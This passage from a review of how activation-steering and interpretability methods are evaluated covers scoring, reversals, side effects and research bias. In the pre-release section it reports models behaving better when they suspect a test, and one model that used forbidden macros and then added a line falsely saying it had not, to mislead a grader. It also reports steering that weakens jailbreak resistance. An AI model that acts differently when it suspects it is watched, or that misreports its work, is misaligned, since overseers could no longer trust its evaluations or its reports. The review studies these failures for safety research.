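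Pres and colleagues therefore proposed scoring whole replies by their probability. For each behaviour, they took 50 open-ended prompts, had GPT-4 write one reply that showed the behaviour and one that showed the opposite, and measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each. On the quarter of replies where the unsteered model least favoured the target, steering towards quick rewards lowered the log-likelihood of the opposite replies by 0.05 and that of the replies showing the behaviour by 0.02. The gap between them grew by 0.03, which would count as success on a log-odds measure even though the replies showing the behaviour had become less likely.

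One weakness of this method is that GPT-4's replies may be unlike anything Llama would write. *Where to Steer* (2026), which chooses the layer to steer separately for each input, also compares the probabilities of a positive and a negative response, by summing the log-probabilities of each response's tokens. This sum falls as a response gets longer, so a long formal reply would score below a short informal one just because of its length. Averaging over tokens reduces the problem.

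Later studies had models write freely and scored what they wrote. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, applied published steering vectors to two Llama 2 models and had three judge models score 918 replies. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180. The vector for hallucination increased hallucination in both multiple-choice and free-text tests. The vector for refusal produced a large gain in multiple choice and none in free text. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, produced no gain in multiple choice but a clear one in free text, so a multiple-choice test can also miss a real effect.

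Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, shows that testing on more questions of the same kind doesn't help. He steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, fixed the layer and strength, and then tested them on new multiple-choice questions. The average gain in the probability of the matching answer was 12.5 percentage points on the questions he used for choosing the settings and 12.4 on the new ones. He then gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and had a blinded judge model score the replies from 0 to 4:

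| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Raj did not check this judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences such as 2.62 versus 2.51 mean little. However, the multiple-choice gains on refusal and hallucination clearly did not carry over.

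One reason for such failures is that a vector may represent the answer's letter rather than its meaning. Gao and colleagues computed vectors from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. A vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, but under all five new assignments the vectors mostly kept favouring the old letters. The effect on the old letters was 3.0 to 4.1 in log-likelihood, while the effect on the intended meanings ranged from −1.0 to 2.2. On a different dataset of moral judgments, the vectors favoured the meaning over the old letter every time. The researcher's v comes from emails, which have no lettered options. If she had computed it from a multiple-choice quiz about formality, she would need to reassign the letters before trusting the score.

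Vectors can also fail to transfer between kinds of writing. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that style vectors had markedly different effects when the models wrote emails and summaries than in the setting used to compute the vectors. The effect of a vector for writing like a tweet became stronger, and that of one for writing in the second person became weaker.

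### Vectors that reverse on some prompts

Suppose steering with v raises the log-odds of a formal answer by 3 on 60 prompts and lowers them by 2 on the other 40. The average change is +1, which looks like modest success, but on 40% of prompts the effect is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering often works backwards on individual questions. They steered two models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line to the log-odds of the answer that matched the behaviour, so a negative slope meant that steering made that answer less likely. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. Part of the variation came from the answer format.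 Models were easier to steer in one dataset when the matching answer was labelled "B", and in another when it was labelled "A", although the researchers had balanced the letters when they computed the vectors.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on 36 datasets with one of the same models, Llama 2 7B. Steering lowered the log-odds of the matching answer on about a third of questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. They tried seven ways of prompting the model when computing the vectors, and none was clearly more reliable than the others.

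The 50% share of reversals means little without their size, because a vector with no real effect would also shift about half the questions slightly in the wrong direction. But Tan and colleagues found that in some datasets the questions fell into two separate clusters, one of them clearly negative, a pattern that small random shifts would not produce.

Reversals are partly predictable. Braun and colleagues found fewer of them when the difference in activations between matching and opposing answers pointed in a similar direction from pair to pair. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) suggests that reversals occur when the model's representation of a behaviour is too complicated for a single direction to capture. If that is right, a high rate of reversal is evidence against the theory that the model represents formality along v, even when the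 average effect is positive.

Work from 2026 has explained some steering failures and reduced others. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers and checks how often they already give the right word. In each of five models, the best layer's score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked across 24 pairs of concepts. The test covers only single-word answers. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute failures to a small part of the steering vector to which the model is extremely sensitive. Removing that part improved free-text results in all 25 conditions they tested.

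Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that some vectors distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it very well, yet consistently weakened the concept when added. They could identify many of these vectors without generating text, by measuring each vector's effect on later layers, and reversing the vectors' sign improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments. This reversal is easy to correct because it affects a whole vector. The reversals that Tan and colleagues found differ from prompt to prompt, so changing a vector's sign would fix steering on some prompts and reverse it on others.

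The original finding therefore still holds, though there are now better explanations for it and partial remedies. Most of the evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, but *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and many of the models showed no improvement. A paper on steering should report how many prompts moved the wrong way and by how much, alongside the average.

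### Usefulness as a test

Another way to test an interpretability method is to use it for a task that people already need done. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from such a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Classifiers built on SAE features generalised worse to unfamiliar kinds of request than a simple linear classifier on the raw activations, and the team decided to put less work into SAEs.

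Later that year, Peng, Movva and colleagues responded to this and similar results with a paper advising researchers to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Harmful intent is a known concept, and anyone with labelled examples of it can train a classifier directly. An SAE might still reveal something that nobody thought to label. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the uses that first made SAEs attractive for controlling models. Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAE steering differently, arguing that bad labels had made the features look worse than they were.

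Neither the results nor the replies settle whether SAE features are the model's own units of computation. A practical failure is evidence against a theory only to the extent that the theory predicted success. If the model used one feature for harmful intent, a classifier built on that feature should have worked on unfamiliar requests, so DeepMind's result is some evidence against that idea. But we would expect the same result if the model has such a feature and the SAE failed to find it. In AxBench, SAE steering performed worse than prompting, but no theory about features predicts that steering with them should beat a plain instruction.

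In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the claim that interpretability research has led to no improvements. He cites a 2013 method for visualising image networks, which led to a record-setting classifier, and the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns), which inspired better designs for another type of language model. He also counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes the claim easier to rebut. A design can also improve a model even if the explanation that inspired it is wrong.

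Potts concedes more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to, and that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on behavioural testing in the near term.

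### Models with a planted trait

Nobody knows in advance what an interpretability method should find in an ordinary model. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden trait, and check whether the method finds that trait.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked whether the result depends on how the model acquired the trait. They used three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven methods to train 61 models of about a billion parameters each, starting from OLMo 2 or Gemma 3. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that mentioned the trait indirectly, and some from pairs of replies in which one was marked as better. The most realistic method included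 the trait in the preference data from OLMo's original training. They also trained 96 student models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a trait.

A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to identify than one that mentions them occasionally. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same trait showed it about equally often. In nearly all cases, the rate was within 6 percentage points of a reference model's rate.

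One of the methods they tested was steering. They computed the average difference in activations between the trained model and the original one, added it while the trained model answered unrelated questions, and showed the answers to a language model that did not know the trait. A judge model then graded its guess. Another method used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The oracles' success varied greatly with the training:

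| Models | Success in identifying the trait |
| --- | --- |
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Directly trained by the most realistic method | 10.8% |
| All students | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The most realistic training method also gave the lowest or second-lowest steering scores in almost every comparison. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods changed with the trait, the starting model and the interpretability method. Earlier work had found that mixing unrelated text into the training data hides traits. Here, it made the oracles less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and about as accurate in the other four. Shuffling the order of the training data barely changed the results, so random variation between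 training runs probably doesn't explain the differences.

A method's success on a single model organism may depend on how that model was trained. The models in this study were small and the traits harmless, so the exact percentages may not apply to a large model that has learned to deceive. The comparison still suggests that the usual training methods make traits too easy to find.

Planting a trait also gives the researcher only part of the answer she needs. If she trains a model to write formally to ambassadors, she knows that it does so, but not whether it uses one direction at layer 15. To know the mechanism, she needs a model in which someone built it by hand, such as the two that passed all of Shi and colleagues' circuit tests. Those models are far simpler than a language model that writes emails.

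### Interventions in pre-release assessments

Developers now use interventions when they assess models before release. According to the system card (the report published with the model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Misaligned behaviour then became more common in some scenarios, which suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

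For two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a method that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly require the descriptions to be true. They contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Claims were more accurate when they concerned broad themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred over several tokens.

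Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. In their most convincing case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The team then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. This strongly confirms the descriptions because the data are independent of them. It is also close to the kind of success that Potts said was missing, although the fault was minor.

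In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. According to the graph, the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. This check is weaker than checking against the training data, because the descriptions and the graph are both interpretations of the same activations and could be wrong in the same way.

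The team also turned descriptions into steering vectors. They edited a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. This worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. Even a success was weak evidence of planning, because a vector built from text about mice may simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

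Their next experiment avoided that problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering with the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, and the model still always answered with a number. Since the edit changed only the reward, it did not directly promote any odd number. However, a random vector is an easy control to beat. A vector from an equally large edit about something else would have been a better control.

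The experiment followed up on a finding about Mythos Preview. During training, that model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. The steering result shows that such descriptions can capture how a model represents rewards, but it comes from a different model and a much simpler task, so it does not confirm what Mythos Preview was doing.

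Whether a model privately suspects a test is harder to check, because nobody can observe the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. They compared tests with real use, made test scenarios more realistic, and steered the model's representation of being in a test. The method's descriptions mentioned testing more or less often as predicted, even where the model wrote almost nothing about it. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. The results support using the descriptions to compare sets of conversations, but a description is weaker evidence about any single conversation, because a mention of testing could be one of the method's false claims.

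## Side effects and how many of them go unmeasured

A theory about a steering vector also predicts what the vector should not change. If v represents only formality, adding it should make the notes more formal without affecting the model's arithmetic or its refusal of dangerous requests. If the steered model also starts to agree with whatever the user says, v may be a mixture of formality and deference, or α may be large enough to disrupt other computations. The researcher will detect this side effect only if she measures something besides formality.

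Goyal and Daumé illustrate their three kinds of specificity with overrefusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. One of their examples is a request for help making a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. Steering against overrefusal is effective if the model starts to answer such requests. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated skills, as before. Control specificity requires the model to keep refusing to explain how to build a bomb, and robust specificity requires it to keep refusing even when the request includes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

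Of the 12 earlier papers and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight had measured general specificity, two had measured control specificity, and none had measured robust specificity. Three had measured none of the three kinds. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) had already criticized many steering papers for ignoring damage to the model's performance or measuring it in ways that understated it.

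### Early evidence from Claude

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 SAE features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They tracked general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which tests for nine kinds of stereotype, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

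For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on general ability, while steering outside that range made scores fall sharply. Anthropic called the range a "sweet spot", but steering within it still had side effects on bias. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs changed it by only 3.9 points.

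Someone who had checked only MMLU would have missed all of these side effects. Anthropic's explanation is that a feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, which need not match the effect of turning it up. The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. They also applied the steering to both the user's question and the reply, so some side effects may come from the model misreading the question.

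### Harmful requests in disguise

Goyal and Daumé steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters against overrefusal, using five methods. They took precautions to protect proper refusals. The training examples included harmful requests that the model had rightly refused, and they chose the strength that most increased answers to harmless requests relative to answers to harmful ones. To test robust specificity, they added 25 known jailbreak prompts to 100 harmful requests. These are the results for difference-in-means, the method that produced v:

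| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Fluency and exam scores mostly did not fall, so the intervention would have looked successful if only efficacy and general specificity had been measured. But jailbreaks became more effective in all four models, whichever method Goyal and Daumé used. They suggest this happens because the activations for a jailbroken request lie close to those for a harmless one, so a vector that pushes the model towards answering harmless requests also pushes it towards answering disguised harmful ones.

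Part of the contrast between the last two columns comes from the models' rates of safe replies before steering. In log-odds, the 8B Llama's rate fell by about 0.9 on plain harmful requests and 1.2 on jailbreaks, and the 3B Llama's fell by 1.0 and 1.2. The vector therefore weakened both kinds of refusal by similar amounts in these models, but the percentages for plain requests barely moved because the models had been handling nearly all of them safely. In Qwen and Gemma, the difference between plain and disguised requests is real. A control test on which the model scores close to 100% can easily miss a side effect, so the researcher should include requests that the unsteered model refuses only some of the time.

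Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to answer from a passage in the prompt rather than from what they had learned in training. The steered models still answered well when there was no passage, but irrelevant passages led them to wrong answers more often. For example, if a passage named the team that won a basketball championship in 1996, a model might give that team when asked who won in 1994.

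### Averages that hide the change

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at a wider range of behaviours. They applied five steering methods to three models and used 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour. They steered the models to stop refusing, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured how far everything else moved:

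entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The average covers the datasets outside the area they were trying to change. Squaring makes gains and losses both count.

Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep talking, and for moral and political judgments. The worst drop on a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left by up to 28% and another's to the right by up to 25%. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. This is a problem because researchers usually check for side effects with exam questions, and those scores may be among the least likely to change.

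Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. Removing this filter made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled the entanglement. Steering only when the prompt resembled the kind it was intended for reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them. Siu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the cause may be superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts share directions.

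Entanglement is a useful summary, but it doesn't show which datasets changed. If the score on one of 16 datasets moves by 40 percentage points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is √(0.4² / 16) = 0.1. It is also 0.1 if all 16 scores move by 10 points. Siu and colleagues publish the separate scores, so readers can see where the change happened.

An aggregate score for the target behaviour can hide side effects. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered models against social stereotypes. In models that had received only their initial training, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and the aggregate scores hid this.

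In an invented example, a model completes 100 sentences, choosing a stereotyped, counter-stereotyped or unrelated ending for each. Its score is the number of counter-stereotyped choices minus the number of stereotyped ones.

| | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unrelated | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 45 | 35 | 20 | −10 |
| First vector | 35 | 45 | 20 | +10 |
| Second vector | 45 | 55 | 0 | +10 |

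Both vectors raise the score by 20, but with the second, the model still chooses stereotypes as often as before. Reporting the three counts would show this difference. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more.

### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has the most thorough count of side effects. The researchers listed 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, using analogies, taking the initiative and detecting harmful intent. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each one in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. For each of these, they found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. They then generated 20 replies to each of 96 prompts,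 four at each of five strengths, and had a judge model score every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for one behaviour as α increased. The side effect is the average slope over the 96 prompts, scaled to the range of strengths:

Δ = width of the range of α × average slope

If α runs from −0.05 to 0.05 and the politeness score rises by 3 points per unit of α, the score changes by Δ = 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points over that range. To decide whether an effect was real, the researchers divided the average slope by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 96 slopes divided by √96. They corrected for making more than 3,000 such comparisons in each model.

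| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vectors tested | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of pairs with a side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Noise in the judge's scores can't explain side effects of this size, because random directions in a small control moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

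Many side effects occur together, so a vector with 33 of them has fewer than 33 separate faults. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the effects. In this pattern, vectors that make the model elaborate tend to raise initiative, examples and step-by-step help, and lower brevity. But about half of the individual side effects are mostly due to something else, and differences in reply length explain at most 19% of the variation.

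Side effects also depend on which behaviour one steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% did so in opposite directions.

Researchers often compare two steering vectors by their cosine and assume that similar vectors have similar effects. This can't always work, because the cosine is the same in both directions and side effects can differ. For example, steering towards thoroughness and steering towards uncertainty have opposite effects on each other, so a prediction based on their cosine must be wrong in one direction. The best measure of similarity in the study explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects among behaviours held out from the fit. A vector with a low cosine to the model's refusal direction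 can therefore still change how often the model refuses.

The weakest part of the study is the scoring. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (correlation 0.93), but the human check covered only 15 behaviours. Its one rater was an author, who corrected ratings drafted by a language model. The corrected ratings met the study's own standard, a correlation of 0.70 with the judge, for only four of the 15 behaviours. The side effects on the judge's scores are consistent and reproducible, but it is uncertain how many a reader would notice, especially since the typical one is a quarter of a point or less.

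### Forecasting side effects

The same study tried to predict side effects without steering. It used two things learned from ordinary, unsteered replies. One is a map, W, that predicts the activation a few layers further on from the activation at the steered layer. The other is a probe for each behaviour, a vector r that predicts the judge's score from that later activation. To forecast the effect of v on politeness, the researchers carry v forward with W and multiply the result by the politeness probe:

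forecast = (Wv) · r

In a three-dimensional toy case, let Wv = (0.5, 0.2, 1.0) and r = (0.4, −1.0, 0.3). The forecast is Wv · r = 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.3, so politeness should rise. The forecast for the effect of politeness on formality can have the opposite sign, because v and r play different roles.

The researchers tested the method on vectors or behaviours they had held out, using only behaviours with reliable probes. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Noise in the measurements would have limited even a perfect forecast to a correlation of about 0.8 or 0.9.

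Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be strongest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own strongest 10%, and the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. The new method's advantage is that it also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

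The forecasts were worse at finding the largest side effects. The strongest tenth of forecasts included only about a fifth of them, and how easily each behaviour had moved under other vectors predicted their size better. Forecasts can help a researcher choose what to measure first, but they aren't evidence that v has no other side effects.

### The chance of missing every side effect

Suppose that v changes 25 of the 66 behaviours other than formality, which is within the range that the study found. A paper tests three of the 66, chosen at random. The probability that it misses every side effect is

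(41/66) × (40/65) × (39/64) ≈ 0.23

So almost one such paper in four would report no side effects, and on average a paper would find about one of the 25. If a paper tested six behaviours, its chance of finding no side effects would fall to about 5%, but it would still find only two or three.

The calculation assumes that each test detects any side effect that exists. A test with few prompts would miss many changes of 0.2 points, and a test where scores are already near the maximum could miss larger ones. Researchers also don't choose their tests at random. The real chance of missing every side effect is higher if they choose general exam questions and scores on these change as little as reasoning scores did in the experiments by Siu and colleagues. It may be lower if they choose behaviours close to the target.

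### Efficacy plotted against side effects

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, the set of tests they used to compare 23 steering methods. One of its 15 measures is how strongly the replies express the target concept. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and safety. The other three concern training data and prompts in other languages.

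They also varied the strength of each method that allowed it, because results at one strength can be misleading. Here are two invented methods for making text more formal:

| Strength | Method A: gain in formality | Method A: side effects | Method B: gain in formality | Method B: side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
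| Strong | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.15 |

Method A may have fewer side effects than method B when both produce the same small gain, but more when both produce the same large gain. A paper that tests A at a weak setting and B at a strong one will report that A has far fewer side effects. Plotting side effects against efficacy for each method shows where the curves cross and B becomes the better choice. Goyal and Daumé noticed that the methods with the largest gains often reduced resistance to jailbreaks the most. They tested each method at one chosen strength, so this may be partly because they applied some methods more strongly than others.

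On both of the Gemma models that Yang and colleagues tested, side effects generally grew as the target concept became stronger. Prompting kept its lead over activation steering at every strength: some methods expressed the concept more, but only with larger combined side effects. The strongest was A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. These results are for the 2B model on a sample of 50 concepts, with changes measured on scales from 0 to 2:

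| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of relevance in other languages | Loss of fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

A-PSR may be worth its side effects for someone who needs the concept to be as strong as possible. Difference-in-means is worse than prompting in every column. Its gain was also 0.31 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but its losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. As in the jailbreak results, the target effect carried over to new prompts while the side effects got worse. An English-only test would have understated the losses in the other languages by more than half.

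### Eleven measures in one number

To compare the curves, Yang and colleagues combined the eleven side effects. They divided the deterioration on each measure by the length of its scale, so that a fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 out of 2 counts as 0.2. They then took the average:

combined side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A-PSR scored 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one, an average loss of about a tenth of each scale.

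Equal weights are a choice, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. They counted prompting as unbeaten if no other method had both a stronger concept and a lower combined side effect. When every set was equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. This dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger when most of the weight was on a few measures. The result for prompting therefore doesn't depend on equal weights, though someone who cares about only one or two measures could still have reason to prefer another method.

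An average of eleven measures can also make a serious problem look minor. In Goyal and Daumé's experiment, difference-in-means reduced the 8B Llama's safe replies to jailbreaks by 28 percentage points. If that were the only change, it would add about 0.025 (0.28 / 11) to the combined score. The measures in SteerScope also ranked the methods differently, and the ranking for wrongly refusing harmless requests agreed little or not at all with most of the others. For a company worried about jailbreaks, the curve for that measure is more useful than the combined score.

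Another problem with this average is that improvements cancel out losses. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on tests unrelated to the concept. On the 2B model, reversing the vector removed some of the gains on MMLU or turned them into losses, which suggests that those gains came from the vector's direction and not from small disturbances in general. For a researcher testing whether v represents only formality, a rise in the MMLU score is as much a side effect as a fall, even if a user would welcome it. She should use absolute or squared changes, as Siu and colleagues did, so that gains and losses both count.

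### Side effects that the theory allows

A correct theory may predict some side effects. Suppose that people who opposed abortion in a model's training texts also tended to oppose immigration. An intervention that makes the model's answers more opposed to abortion should then also change its answers about immigration, even if the feature it alters represents only abortion.

Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, report evidence from Anthropic's experiments that Claude links abortion and immigration. They used prompts to tell Claude what view of abortion to hold, then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% when told that it generally opposed abortion. The gap was smaller at the extremes, where strong support for abortion rights gave 41% and strong opposition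 gave 48%. Prompts about immigration also changed its answers about abortion. These results show that the model connects the two topics even when nobody steers its activations. The 21.6-point side effect of the abortion feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is mislabeled.

The researcher can make the same comparison for v, checking its side effects against those of adding "write formally" to the prompt when both make the notes equally formal. If both also make the notes longer and more polite, these changes are probably part of the model's concept of formality. If v also makes jailbreaks more effective and the prompt doesn't, the link between concepts is a poor explanation for that effect.

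Links of this kind probably don't explain most of the side effects in the study of 67 behaviours. If they did, behaviours that change together under steering should also tend to appear together in ordinary replies. But the strongest pattern in unsteered replies accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, compared with 64% for the strongest pattern under steering, and the two patterns had little in common. The asymmetry between behaviours is weaker evidence against such links, because real links could produce opposite effects. For example, a thorough answer has more room for caveats, while an answer that starts by admitting uncertainty may end sooner.

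*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) also found asymmetric effects between behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that different behaviours share internal representations, which is compatible with both explanations. A model might use the same directions for two behaviours because they are related, or because it has too few dimensions to keep unrelated ones apart.

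A researcher can also easily invent a link after seeing the results. Formality could plausibly make a model more cautious, because officials write formally, or more compliant, because servants do. If she accepts either explanation afterwards, no side effect on refusals can count against her theory. She has to decide what formality should change, and in which direction, before she adds v, as with the length of the notes.

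## Researchers' choices, confirmation bias and attempts to replicate

Inventing a link to explain an awkward side effect is just one way an honest researcher can arrive at a false success. She only needs to make reasonable choices after seeing how each one affects the result.

### How reasonable choices add up

Suppose that v has no effect on formality. The researcher adds it at layer 15, and the notes look much the same as before. She had no strong reason to choose layer 15, so she tries layers 12, 18 and 20, and layer 18 looks slightly better. She tries four strengths there and keeps the best. Nothing changes on prompts about invoices, so she decides that people write formally about invoices anyway and drops those prompts. The judge model's formality scores barely move, but more of the notes now open with "Dear", and she reports that instead because it is easier to measure. In her paper,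 she states that v makes notes more formal (p < 0.05) and prints the three most formal notes.

She could have defended the opposite of each of these decisions just as well. If the invoices had shown the largest effect, she would have kept them on the grounds that they were the most realistic prompts in the set.

The printed notes are even weaker evidence. If one unsteered note in 20 sounds formal by chance, 200 notes steered with a useless vector will include about ten formal ones, and the best three will look convincing.

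Researchers who steer with SAE features have even more choices. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found more than 150 features in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels mention coffee. Which features are available also depends on the SAE. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Such choices can change the conclusion about a whole method. Jørgensen and Hansen brought SAE steering close to LoRA's score by choosing features and labels differently, and they explained how they chose. If another team had tried ten ways of choosing and reported only the best, its paper could have looked much the same.

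### Checking disappointments harder than successes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. In work with code, it often leads researchers to debug unevenly. A researcher who expects the steered notes to be formal searches for a mistake when they come out informal, but writes up the result without a similar search when they come out formal.

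Suppose a researcher tests 100 vectors that do nothing, and mistakes in the code or the scoring make ten of them look effective. She accepts those ten. She then checks the other 90 tests, changes something that looks wrong in each, and runs them again. Mistakes again make one in ten look effective, so she ends up with 19 false successes, even if many of her changes were improvements. If she had checked the first ten just as carefully, she would have removed some or all of them.

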